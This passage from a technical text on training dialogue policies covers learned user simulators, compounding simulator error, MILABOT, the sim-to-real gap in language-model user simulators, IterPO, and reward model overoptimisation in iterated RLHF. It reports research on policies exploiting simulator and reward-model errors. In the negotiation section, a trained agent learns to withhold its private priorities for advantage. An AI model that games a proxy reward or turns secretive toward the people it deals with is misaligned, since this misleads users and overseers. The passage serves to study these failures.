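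A perfect discriminator trained on equal numbers of real and simulated conversations would output $p_{\text{real}}(x)/(p_{\text{real}}(x) + p_{\text{sim}}(x))$ for a conversation $x$. An output of 0.45 means the conversation is 0.82 times as likely with real users as with the world model, and 0.55 means it is 1.22 times as likely. The filter thus keeps conversations that the world model produces about as often as real users do, but it cannot add behaviour that the world model never produces.

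Su and colleagues tested the filter on the same booking task, again with a scripted user, and without the rule that reduces planning. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 | Epoch 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No planning | 44.7 | 70.0 | 78.7 |
| 4 simulated turns per real turn, no filter | 54.7 | 71.3 | 80.7 |
| 4 simulated, filter | 74.7 | 68.0 | 72.0 |
| 9 simulated, no filter | 57.3 | 55.3 | 48.0 |
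| 9 simulated, filter | 63.3 | 70.0 | 66.7 |
| 9 simulated, untrained filter | 71.3 | 84.0 | 74.0 |

With nine simulated turns per real turn and no filter, performance got worse as training went on. The filter prevented this. With four simulated turns per real turn, the filter helped a great deal at first, but by epoch 300 filtered planning scored lower than both unfiltered planning and no planning. Each score comes from 150 test conversations (three runs of 50), so the margin of error is about 7 or 8 points, and differences between training runs add to it.

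The discriminator in the last row is untrained. Its weights are random, so it cannot recognise a realistic conversation, yet with nine simulated turns it did better than the trained one at all three points. Part of the improvement may therefore come from something other than rejecting unrealistic conversations, such as a difference in how the system stores simulated turns.

People who tested the systems from epoch 100 succeeded significantly more often with the filtered version than with either alternative. The filtered version also did best when Su and colleagues added new kinds of request every 20 epochs during training, much as a product might gain features between retraining rounds.

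### How small errors build up

Why would a fairly good simulator make a policy worse? Part of the answer is that its errors accumulate over a conversation. The total variation distance measures how much the predicted distribution of the next message, $\hat P$, differs from the real one, $P$:

$$\text{TV}(P, \hat P) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x \big|P(x) - \hat P(x)\big|$$

The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. If the distance between simulated and real user responses is at most 0.05 at every turn, each turn adds at most 0.05 to the distance between whole conversations, which gives a bound of 0.5 after ten turns. The exact worst case is a little lower, $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, because conversations that have already diverged cannot diverge again.

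| Simulated turns | Sum of the errors | Exact worst case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.64 |

If the return is between 0 and 1, the simulator's estimate of a policy's value can be wrong by the same amount.

Planning keeps the strategy with the highest simulated return, so it favours strategies whose returns the simulator overestimates, just as choosing the reply with the highest reward score favours replies that the reward model overrates. Simulator errors would be less harmful if they affected all policies equally. Suppose a support system can send the advice "Please restart the device", which never solves the problem, but 5% of the time the simulated customer wrongly writes that it worked. A policy that repeats the advice for ten turns succeeds in 40% of simulated conversations and in none of the real ones.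 Sending a reset link solves the problem in 35% of conversations, both simulated and real, so planning over ten turns selects the useless advice.

Short rollouts reduce this risk. Instead of simulating a whole conversation, the system starts from a point in a real one, simulates $h$ turns, and uses a value function for the rest:

$$\hat G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{h-1} r_{t+h-1} + \gamma^h V(s_{t+h})$$

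With $h = 2$, the useless advice succeeds in only 10% of simulations. A value function trained on real conversations would add nothing to this estimate, because the advice never worked in those conversations, so the reset link would score higher. But a value function trained on long simulations would reintroduce the same error. Short rollouts also make planning depend more on the value function, which has the problems described in the previous section.

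The limit of 0.05 must hold in the conversations that the new policy creates as well as in the logged ones. A world model fitted to old logs has little data on how users respond to new behaviour. Su and colleagues' results suggest that this can be a serious problem. When they never updated the world model and used nine simulated turns per real turn, the success rate fell from 34.7% at epoch 100 to 24.0% at epoch 200 and 0% at epoch 300. With four simulated turns, it fell from 58.7% to 22.7%. Peng and colleagues also tested a world model that they never updated, but they reduced planning late in training, and their system still improved slightly. These results give an operator who retrains in rounds a strong reason to refit the simulator on each new log.

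### MILABOT: planning from real conversation histories

MILABOT's developers tested a policy trained in a learned simulator against several alternatives on real users. Serban, Sankar and colleagues built the system for Amazon's Alexa Prize, a university competition for chatbots that make small talk, and describe it in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017). MILABOT has 22 response generators, including templates, search tools and neural networks. Some questions, such as what the bot is called, have a fixed answer. Otherwise, a policy picks one of the candidate replies.

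Serban and colleagues compared six policies:

- A fixed rule used a question-answering service when it had an answer, and otherwise used Alicebot, a set of conversation templates.
- The crowd-rating policy picked the reply with the highest predicted rating. Its network learned from 199,678 ratings of candidate replies, on a scale from 1 to 5, by paid workers. This network was also the starting point for the other four learned policies.
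- A policy-gradient method trained on logged conversations and the scores that Alexa users gave at the end. It used an importance weight for the current reply only, not the product over the conversation.
- Two further policies replaced the crowd ratings or the users' scores with the output of a model that predicted user scores. This model was poor. On test conversations, its rank correlation with real scores was only 0.19.
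- A Q-learning policy trained inside a simulator that Serban and colleagues call the Abstract Discourse MDP.

The simulator predicts only three properties of the user's next message, not its text: which of ten dialogue acts it is, whether its sentiment is negative, neutral or positive, and whether it is generic. That gives $10 \times 3 \times 2 = 60$ possible abstract states. In each simulated turn, the simulator draws a real conversation history whose last message has the current properties, and the policy picks a reply to it. The crowd-rating network predicts how good the reply is, which gives a reward between −2 and 2. Three small networks then predict the properties of the next message, and the simulator draws another real history that matches.

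Every decision therefore starts from text that a real user wrote, so odd simulated sentences cannot accumulate. However, the abstract state does not include the topic, so consecutive turns may be unrelated, and a conversation about rabbits can continue as one about films. The networks' predictions were also only modestly informative. After training on about 350,000 of 499,757 recorded transitions, they were as uncertain as a choice among 19.5 equally likely states, compared with 23.9 for predictions based only on overall frequencies. Serban and colleagues tried discount factors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Even at 0.5, a reward three turns later counts for only an eighth of its value, so the policy could not plan far ahead.

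Alexa users who started a conversation got one of the policies at random. The table gives each policy's average score on a scale of 1 to 5, with 95% confidence intervals. The "Estimate" column gives an off-policy evaluation made beforehand from old logs.

| Policy | Estimate | 29 July–6 August | 6–15 August | 15–21 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | — | 2.86 ± 0.22 | — | — |
| Crowd ratings | 2.06 | 2.80 ± 0.21 | — | — |
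| Crowd ratings, tuned to predicted user scores | 0.94 | 2.74 ± 0.21 | — | — |
| Policy gradient | 2.45 | 2.86 ± 0.21 | 3.06 ± 0.12 | 3.03 ± 0.18 |
| Policy gradient, predicted user scores | 1.29 | 2.84 ± 0.23 | — | — |
| Q-learning in the simulator | 2.08 | 3.15 ± 0.20 | 2.92 ± 0.12 | 3.06 ± 0.17 |

Q-learning scored highest in the first evaluation, and Serban and colleagues report that its lead over every other policy was statistically significant. They used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the expected direction. The lead over the fixed rule was 0.29 ± 0.30, so a two-tailed test would just miss significance, and comparing Q-learning with five other policies requires a stricter threshold.

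The later tests did not confirm Q-learning's lead. Policy gradient scored higher in the second and Q-learning was marginally ahead in the third, but neither difference was significant. Averaged over all three tests and weighted by precision, Q-learning scored 0.01 points lower than policy gradient, with a margin of error of 0.13. Serban and colleagues suggest that the audience changed as the school holidays ended. Q-learning chose riskier replies, such as search results and newspaper comments, and adults may have been less tolerant of its mistakes than children. Chance would explain the pattern just as well, since the best of six policies in one test usually does less well in the next.

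The comparison with policy gradient is also weak evidence about simulation itself, because the two policies learned from different rewards. The crowd-rating policy is a better reference because it used the same predicted ratings as Q-learning but did not consider later turns. Q-learning beat it by 0.35 ± 0.29, which is some evidence that even this crude form of planning helped. However, Serban and colleagues included the crowd-rating policy only in the first test. The simulator did not predict Q-learning's advantage either, since Q-learning's average return there was −6.54, against −6.46 for the crowd-rating policy.

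All three tests have other limits. Serban and colleagues had to ignore conversations without a score, and they suspect that users who gave no score were often dissatisfied. They also discarded scores from returning users, which avoids counting anyone twice but leaves out the most loyal users. Scores from different tests are not comparable. Serban, Sankar and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot (Short Version)*, mention small changes to the system between the first two tests. They report about 200 scores per policy in the first test and 600 in the second, but the two versions of the paper describe the number of ratings in the third test differently.

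The off-policy estimates would have been a poor basis for choosing a policy. They were much higher for policy gradient than for Q-learning, and one was 0.94, below the scale's minimum of 1. Serban and colleagues had warned that the truncated weights biased the estimates, and that policy gradient had an unfair advantage because it was trained to maximise the same biased quantity.

### How closely language models imitate users

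Language models can write whole messages, so they avoid the most obvious limits of scripts and abstract states, but they still behave differently from people. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They used 165 customer service tasks from τ-bench, a test in which an agent changes flight bookings and handles shop orders, and compared 451 people playing the customer with 31 simulators, all with the same agent.

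| Share of user messages | People | GPT-4o as the user |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Changing strategy | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues turn each such pair into a score from 0 to 100. If $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ the human rate, the score is $100 \times 2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$. GPT-4o's score for short messages would be $100 \times 2/30 \approx 7$. They combine these scores into four measures of behaviour, then average those four with two other measures. One compares how often the agent succeeds with simulated and human users, and the other compares the simulator's ratings of the agent with people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 on this index, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. Models with more general ability were not reliably better at imitating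 users.

Most general-purpose simulators also made the agent look better than it was. It completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators, which tend to give all the details at once and rarely complain. GPT-5.1 also rated the agent as much more human-like than people did. The benchmark's own reward depends only on whether the final database entry is correct. People judged 70.6% of the conversations with a reward of 0 to be successful, and 33% of those with a reward of 1 to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Training on this reward would therefore often reinforce the wrong conversations, even with a perfect simulated user.

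The people in this study were also paid to follow instructions and had no real flight to change, so genuine customers may be more impatient still. The behaviour measures rely partly on word lists and compare averages over all users, so a simulator could score well without reproducing the differences between users. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) examined that variety in 24 simulators on coding and writing tasks. It found a large gap between real and simulated behaviour, as the simulators lacked some common behaviours and showed others that real users did not. Combining pairs of simulators with different strengths was a first step towards closing the gap.

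Better prompts do not easily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt for GPT-5-mini based on their findings, but the model's index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some behaviours became more human and others less so. *AutoSim* (2026) reports a similar limit when simulating people who search for information. Simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real ones. Changing the model's weights worked better than a short instruction, repeated automatic revision or real examples in the prompt. With those three methods, a classifier given one real and one simulated session could still pick out the simulated one at least 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

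*SimulatorArena* (2025) reports a more positive result, finding that simulators given detailed user profiles can be an effective and cheap substitute for people when evaluating assistants. This need not contradict the other results, because a simulator that is too easy on every assistant may still rank them correctly, which is often enough for evaluation. Training requires a more accurate simulator because the policy adapts to the simulator's errors.

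### Whether the gains carry over to people

In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter assistant with GRPO, varying only the simulated user. All the simulators came from the same 14-billion-parameter model. Some were prompted to play a user, and one was fine-tuned on messages that real users had sent to ChatGPT models. Each simulator received a goal hidden from the assistant. After up to five turns, two language models that were given the goal scored the conversation from 0 to 10, and this score was the reward.

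Training an assistant with a role-playing simulator raised the reward, but 283 people who tried the assistants noticed no improvement. They preferred the trained assistant to the original in 50.6% of comparisons (±4.2 points). An assistant trained with a fine-tuned simulator won 58.1% of comparisons with the original and 57.3% with the one trained with the role-playing simulator (both ±3.8 points).

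Suh and colleagues also used WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations. The assistant writes the final reply in each conversation, and language models judge it.

| Simulator used in training | Wins against the original assistant |
|---|---|
| Role-play | 55.4% |
| Role-play after a real first message | 59.9% |
| Role-play with personas | 61.3% |
| Role-play with personas, newer 32-billion-parameter model | 63.3% |
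| Fine-tuned on real users, 7 billion parameters | 67.9% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 14 billion | 68.4% |
| Fine-tuned on real users, 32 billion | 75.0% |

More realistic role-play helped, but even the smallest fine-tuned simulator did better than the largest role-playing one. The advantage was greatest in creative writing, role-play and editing, where success depends on learning what the user wants, and was not significant in mathematics and coding. These results are the best evidence here that realism matters for training, although Suh and colleagues trained only one assistant per simulator, so chance variation between training runs may explain some of the differences.

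The results seem to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' index, on which UserLM-8B, another model trained to write like a user, scored only 62.0, below most of the prompted models. Differences between the tasks probably explain much of this conflict. A simulated τ-bench customer must follow detailed instructions about a booking, which Zhou and colleagues say the small specialised models did badly. In open conversation, the simulator has less to remember and natural behaviour matters more. A simulator therefore needs testing on the task for which it will train the policy.

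In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) at Meta tried to combine both qualities in one 9-billion-parameter simulator. They trained it on human conversations and on people's reports of why they sent each message and what they thought of the reply. The simulator writes a private thought before each message. In further training, they rewarded it for 13 realistic but difficult behaviours, such as changing the requirements halfway through or not answering a clarifying question.

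Phan and colleagues report that a GPT-5.5 agent on τ-bench succeeds 63.6% of the time with real users and 82.4% to 84.4% of the time when leading commercial models play the user. With purpose-built simulators, including their own, the success rate was within 10.3 points of the rate with real users. But Zhou and colleagues also measured 63.6% with real users, using an older agent, GPT-5.2. If Phan and colleagues reused that number, the stronger agent accounts for part of the gap between real and simulated users, and agents may succeed less often with the purpose-built simulators than with people.

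They then trained agents against the frozen simulator in eight environments. These agents did better than agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user when tested with all nine simulators that neither group had trained with. This is a useful check because the same kind of test agreed with the human results in Suh and colleagues' study. Assistants trained on role-play did much worse with the fine-tuned simulator, but those trained on the fine-tuned simulator did not do much worse with role-play. The evidence is still indirect, since nine language models can behave alike in ways that people do not. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

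## Retraining over several rounds

The methods described so far train one new policy from one log or simulator. Once the operator deploys that policy, the next log records conversations in which the new policy writes every reply, which the first log could not contain. Several rounds of training can therefore reach behaviour that a single round would miss. They can also carry mistakes forward, because each round reuses data, reward models or model weights from earlier ones.

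### Policy iteration with a deployed system

Policy iteration is a classical reinforcement learning method that alternates between two steps. Policy evaluation estimates the Q-function of the current policy, and policy improvement shifts the policy towards replies with higher Q-values. Jiang and colleagues show that an operator can carry out both steps with ordinary tools for single-turn RLHF. Each round of their algorithm, IterPO, works as follows:

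1. The operator deploys the current policy and logs complete conversations.
2. Monte Carlo regression on the logged returns gives the turn-level Q-function of the deployed policy.
3. Single-turn GRPO trains the language model with this Q-function as the reward model. The model writes eight replies to each logged history, and GRPO makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Training needs no user or simulator, because the Q-function estimates how well the rest of the conversation would go. Jiang and colleagues take only one improvement step per log. Further steps would soon move the policy towards replies for which the log has little data.

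The support desk example from the section on long-term value shows what a second round adds. The old policy opens with either a question about the device or a reset link, and opening with the reset link has a value of 0.5. After the question, the policy sends the right link 30% of the time and generic advice otherwise. The right link solves 90% of problems, and the advice solves 20%.

| Policy | Opens with the question | Sends the link after it | Value of the question | Value of the policy |
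|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 30% | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| After round 1 | 10% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| After round 2 | 90% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.78 |

In the first log, the question looks worse than the reset link, so the first update makes the system ask it less often. That update also fixes the follow-up. The second log then shows that the question is worth 0.81, and the second update makes the system ask it more often again.

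This works only because the policy still asks the question 10% of the time. In a log of 400 conversations, 40 would open with it, and the standard error of its estimated value would be about 0.04. If the policy had stopped asking the question after the first update, the second log would contain no examples of it, and the policy would stay at 0.5.

Jiang and colleagues suggest collecting more varied data by prompting the model to choose a tone, reply length or level of emoji use at random. The logged data then comes from a different policy than the ordinary one, so estimating the ordinary policy's Q-function requires importance weights or TD learning.

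### Why improvements at single turns add up

Suppose that in every state, the new policy's replies have an average Q-value at least as high as the old policy's, with both measured by the old policy's Q-function. Jiang and colleagues prove that the new policy then has at least as high a value from any starting point. The proof uses a standard identity. For an old policy $\pi$ and a new policy $\pi'$,

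$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\big(Q^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) - V^{\pi}(s_t)\big)\Big]$$

It follows from replacing $Q^\pi(s_t,a_t)$ with the expected value of $r_t + \gamma V^\pi(s_{t+1})$. The $V^\pi(s_{t+1})$ term from each turn then cancels with the one subtracted at the next turn, which leaves the new policy's return minus $V^\pi(s_1)$. If the new policy's replies are on average at least as good as the old policy's in every state, no turn contributes negatively.

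In the example, the first round gains 0.097. Of this, 0.052 comes from the opening, because the new policy chooses the reset link more often. The better follow-up contributes $0.1 \times 0.9 \times (0.9 - 0.41) \approx 0.044$, where 0.1 is the share of conversations that still open with the question.

The sum covers the states that the new policy reaches, while training uses histories that the old policy produced. GRPO also improves an average over those histories, so the policy may get worse in some states. A real training run therefore only approximates the ideal case that the theorem describes.

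Jiang and colleagues also give a version that allows for errors. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in the estimated Q-function, $\delta$ the amount by which training falls short of the best policy in a state, and $\beta$ the strength of a KL penalty for leaving the old policy. Then

$$V^{\pi'}(s_1) - V^{\pi}(s_1) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\beta\,\text{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi) - \delta - 2\epsilon\big]$$

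where the average runs over the states that the new policy visits, with less weight on later turns. The error counts twice because the Q-function may overrate the new replies and underrate the old ones. The KL term helps because a policy that pays a penalty for moving will move only where the estimated gain covers the penalty.

With a discount of 0.9, the factor in front is 10. If $\epsilon$ is 0.02 and there is no KL penalty, the value could fall by up to 0.4 even with perfect optimisation. If the system replies at most five times in a conversation, the factor is about 4.1 and the value could fall by up to about 0.16.

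Jiang and colleagues use no KL penalty in their experiments, so the bound there limits the damage from a bad round but cannot guarantee an improvement. In practice, $\epsilon$ is also unknown, because it is the worst error over all possible replies, including those that no user has received.

### The test on six negotiation tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested IterPO on negotiations between two copies of the 7-billion-parameter language model Qwen2.5. One copy learned, while the other played the user and stayed unchanged. In each of four rounds, the learner held 400 conversations, four for each of 100 scenarios. The final test used 100 different scenarios, and each method ran with three random seeds.

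The tasks were selling an item on Craigslist, splitting money (the Ultimatum game), dividing objects (Deal or No Deal), dividing camping supplies (CaSiNo), agreeing on a job offer, and negotiating a five-issue project (Alliance). A conversation without agreement earned 0. The discount factor was 0.9, so quick deals scored higher than slow ones.

The table gives average discounted returns on the final test. Single-turn GRPO is IterPO with the discount set to 0, so its Q-function excludes later turns. KTO trains on replies labelled good or bad, without pairing them. The multi-turn version here labels every reply good if the conversation ended in agreement. ArCHer is the offline version, with a small separate critic. Every column except the last uses the checkpoint from each method's best round.

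| Task | Untrained | Single-turn GRPO | Multi-turn KTO | ArCHer | IterPO | IterPO, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Craigslist | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Ultimatum | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Deal or No Deal | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| CaSiNo | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Job offer | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
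| Alliance | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.51 |

IterPO had the highest score on five of the six tasks. Its lead was clearest on Deal or No Deal, where the standard error was 0.01 for IterPO and 0.06 for single-turn GRPO. On Craigslist and CaSiNo, looking ahead made no measurable difference.

Two of the tasks are weaker tests than they appear. The Ultimatum game has only 15 different settings, so its test scenarios repeat the training ones. In Alliance, the first option on every issue is best for both sides, so a policy can do well by always proposing the first options, whatever the other party says.

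IterPO probably lost on CaSiNo because the main difficulty there was reaching a deal, and KTO trains directly on whether the parties agreed. The untrained policy reached a deal in only 66% of conversations, and four rounds of IterPO raised this to 76%. When Jiang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the untrained policy scored 0.02 on CaSiNo, IterPO 0.06 and KTO 0.23. If nearly every conversation fails, nearly all the returns are zero and the Q-function has little to learn from. For such cases, Jiang and colleagues recommend better prompting or some supervised training before the first round.

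IterPO's overall lead was also less convincing with the smaller model. It was clearly ahead only on Alliance (0.83, against 0.43 for the next best) and the job offer (0.40, against 0.27, though with large errors). It tied with KTO on Craigslist and Ultimatum, and came within 0.01 of single-turn GRPO on Deal or No Deal.

Undiscounted rewards also rose on all six tasks, so the gains did not come only from finishing sooner. Jiang and colleagues had another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, compare conversations from before and after training. After training, the Craigslist seller offered to split the difference in 9% of conversations, down from 31%, and the recruiter in the job task revealed its private priorities in 11%, down from 25%. Nobody had asked the recruiter to be more secretive, but secrecy helped it get better deals. The other party was always the same language model, so it is unknown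 how people would respond to these tactics.

### Plateaus and the best checkpoint

Most of the improvement in the agreement rate came early. On Craigslist, it rose from 82.5% to 98.4% after one round and then stayed between 97% and 99%. On Alliance, it rose from 81.2% to 97.0% and then fell slightly. Once nearly every conversation ends in a deal, later rounds can only make the deals better or quicker.

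Later rounds can also lower performance. IterPO's score on Alliance fell from 0.65 at its best round to 0.51 at its last, below KTO (0.60) and single-turn GRPO (0.55). On the 100 training scenarios, the score fell only from 0.71 to 0.66, so the policy may have adapted too closely to them.

Other methods fell further on Deal or No Deal, where the untrained model scored 0.52. Single-turn GRPO dropped from 0.58 to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.14, which suggests that some seeds collapsed and others did not. Supervised fine-tuning on conversations that ended in agreement dropped from 0.50 to 0.24 over four rounds. This method is usually a cautious choice, but it copies bad deals as readily as good ones.

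Jiang and colleagues report the best round because an operator can also keep the best policy seen so far. They pick the round with the highest return on the training scenarios, so the final test does not influence the choice. In their simulation, the other party and the scenarios stay the same, so rounds are comparable. In a real product, a policy deployed in December serves different users and topics from one deployed in October, so a higher average return may not be due to the policy. The operator would have to run both versions at the same time to know which is better.

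### Old comparisons and old reward models

An operator starting a new round has to decide what to keep from earlier rounds. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested three parts of this decision: which preference data to train on, which reward models to use, and which policy to start from.

The policy was a 410-million-parameter language model that answered single instructions. In each of four rounds, it wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model chose the better one. A 70-million-parameter proxy reward model learned from these choices, and PPO then trained the policy against the proxy for 6,000 steps. Most settings ran with eight random seeds.

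After one round, the policy overoptimised so badly that the gold score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. When the policy restarted from the supervised model each round, the gold score stayed positive by the fourth round even at high divergence, however Wolf and colleagues combined the preference data. New comparisons cover the kinds of answers that exploited the previous reward model, so the next reward model learns to score them lower.

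Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best. Using only the latest 1,000, or a sample of the same size drawn from every round, worked less well, but still clearly better than stopping after one round.

Old comparisons can still matter in later rounds. Suppose users like replies of about 60 words, and the original policy writes 100. Annotators compare replies of around 100 words and prefer the shorter ones, so the first reward model scores shorter replies higher and training overshoots to 30 words. In the next round, annotators compare replies of around 30 words and prefer the longer ones. A reward model trained only on those comparisons will score longer replies higher. If the policy restarts from the original model, this reward could push it from 100 words to 150. A reward model trained on both sets can learn that the best length is between 30 and 100 words.

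In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the amount of data probably mattered more than its age. The pooled set had grown to 4,000 comparisons by the fourth round. The mixed sample also covered every round, but it was only slightly better than the latest data alone. The first round may also have been unusually fragile, since reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance in Gao and colleagues' earlier experiments.

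The gains became small after about three rounds. Aouad and colleagues' formula for how much optimisation the feedback can support predicts a similar pattern. If each comparison has the same relevance as in the earlier example ($p = 0.01$), pools of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 comparisons limit the gain to 2.47, 2.73, 2.87 and 2.96 standard deviations of quality. The second round raises the limit by 0.26 and the fourth by only 0.10. An operator who adds the same amount of feedback every round should therefore expect a smaller gain from each successive round.

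Some overoptimisation remained after four rounds in every setting. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, which can reveal errors among the highest-scoring answers even when the average does not. In every round, the two distributions diverged again once the policy was far from its starting point.

Keeping old reward models helped less than keeping old data. Averaging the scores or the weights of all the reward models so far did about as well as using only the newest one. With larger reward models (160 million parameters), averaging the scores or taking the lowest score for each answer did almost as well as pooling the data. However, every old model then has to score every answer during training, so the compute required grows with each round.

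*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) takes a different approach to keeping the reward model up to date. It updates the reward model once after every two policy updates, using comparisons between outputs from different stages of the policy. When the reward model was trained on these comparisons alone, its performance fell slightly. If the newer reply always counts as the better one, the reward model would also learn to reward the faults of an overoptimised policy.

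Repeated retraining is not generally guaranteed to converge. A reward model is stable if retraining on data from the policy it was used to train yields the same reward model. Wolf and colleagues point out that a known proof of convergence requires small changes in the reward model to cause only small changes in the data. Policy optimisation can break this condition, because a small change in scores can make a very different reply the best one.

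### Starting from the last policy or starting again

Continuing from the last policy saves computation and keeps what it has learned, but it was the least reliable choice in Wolf and colleagues' tests. A policy that overoptimised in the second round did not recover, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. A policy restarted from the supervised model each time, with preference data sampled the same way, improved in every round.

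Part of the difference comes from where each round measures its KL penalty. In these experiments, the penalty applied to distance from that round's starting policy. With a fixed reward $r$, the optimum after one round is proportional to $\pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the original model. If this becomes the next reference, the second round multiplies it by $e^{r/\beta}$ again, so after $k$ rounds

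$$\pi_k(a) \propto \pi_0(a)\,e^{k\,r(a)/\beta}$$

The three-reply example from the section on policy forms shows the effect. The base probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the scores are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9, and the multiplier $1/\beta$ is 2.

| Round | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | KL from the last policy | KL from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.61 |
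| 3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.12 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.06 | 1.72 |

Each step looks small, but together the steps take the policy far from the original model. If the policy instead restarts from the original model each time, every round with this reward ends at the result in the first row, and the policy can improve only if the reward model improves.

Wolf and colleagues also tried a compromise, averaging the weights of the policy that started the previous round with those of the policy that round produced. The results improved steadily over the four rounds but never matched those from restarting, and the most overoptimised runs did not recover. Averaging worked better with the larger reward model. Restarting has a drawback too, because each round's policy can move only as far from the supervised model as that round's training allows.

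IterPO continues from the last policy and uses no KL penalty, yet it stayed stable on most tasks, probably in part because it makes only one pass through each small log. Its rewards also come from actual deals, whereas Wolf and colleagues' come from a small model's predictions of preference. Jiang and colleagues' KTO runs kept the untrained model as a fixed reference, and their final scores were within 0.01 of their best-round scores on every task. This result fits Wolf and colleagues' findings, but the methods differ in too many other ways for it to test them.

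Wolf and colleagues' results are better evidence about which choices are risky than about how many rounds of retraining a large system can go through. Their models were tiny by current standards, and the researchers kept training well past the point where most operators would stop. Their simulated judge had one fixed set of preferences, whereas Meta's reward models did poorly on each new batch of real comparisons until retrained. Each task was also a single instruction, so the policy's replies never influenced what a user asked next.

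### Why old returns age differently from old preferences

Wolf and colleagues keep every old comparison, while IterPO discards its old log and fits a new Q-function from scratch. These choices are consistent because the two kinds of data differ. An annotator's preference between two replies does not depend on which policy would have continued the conversation, whereas a return depends partly on the policy's later replies.

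In the support desk example, the question was worth 0.37 under the original policy and 0.81 after the first update. Suppose the operator pools three logs from the original policy with one from the updated policy, and each contains the same number of conversations that open with the question. The average return is $(3 \times 0.37 + 0.81)/4 = 0.48$. This is below the reset link's 0.5, so a Q-function fitted to the pooled returns would rank the link above the question, even though the question is the better opening under the updated policy.

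TD learning does not have this problem, so the ArCHer runs in Jiang and colleagues' test could sample from all the logs collected so far. An operator who prefers Monte Carlo returns can still use old conversations as histories for GRPO training, or to check that the new policy handles old topics, but should not train the Q-function on their returns as if they came from the policy it evaluates.

### What production systems reset and keep

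Repeated retraining of language models began as a way to fix reward models. According to Wolf and colleagues, Anthropic first used it in 2022 because its reward models were unreliable for high-scoring replies, which were rare in the training data. Anthropic restarted the policy from the supervised model in every round.

Meta's social chat models follow a similar pattern. Nie and colleagues describe a training process that starts with Llama 3.1, a general-purpose model with 70 billion parameters. The table compares this process with the two experiments.

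| | Policy starts from | Feedback it learns from | New data per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues' best setting | The supervised model | All comparisons so far | Comparisons on 1,000 instructions |
| IterPO | The last policy | Returns from the latest log | 400 conversations |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | All comparisons so far, plus replies selected from recent traffic | A sample of live traffic and new annotations |

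For each new version, Meta rebuilds the set of selected replies from the latest traffic. The candidate replies come from several models, including 405-billion-parameter versions that Meta trains in parallel but does not deploy. Meta adds safety and tool-use examples, fixes for known failures, and data from Llama 3.1's original training.

Resetting the weights does not remove all of the previous version's influence, because its replies remain in the logged conversations. When those conversations are used as training prompts, the new model can pick up the old one's habits, such as heavy emoji use.

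*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production RLHF as a continuing process in which operators also revise their safety policies and evaluation prompts. These revisions keep tests relevant but make model versions harder to compare. If the test prompts change between March and June, a higher score in June may reflect easier prompts. Scoring both versions on one fixed set of prompts as well would avoid this problem.

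### How long a round should last

Meta deployed eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025, about one a month. The four batches of comparisons described in the section on reward models were 25 to 41 days apart. Alexa's weekly updates and Cursor's five-hour cycle are much faster.

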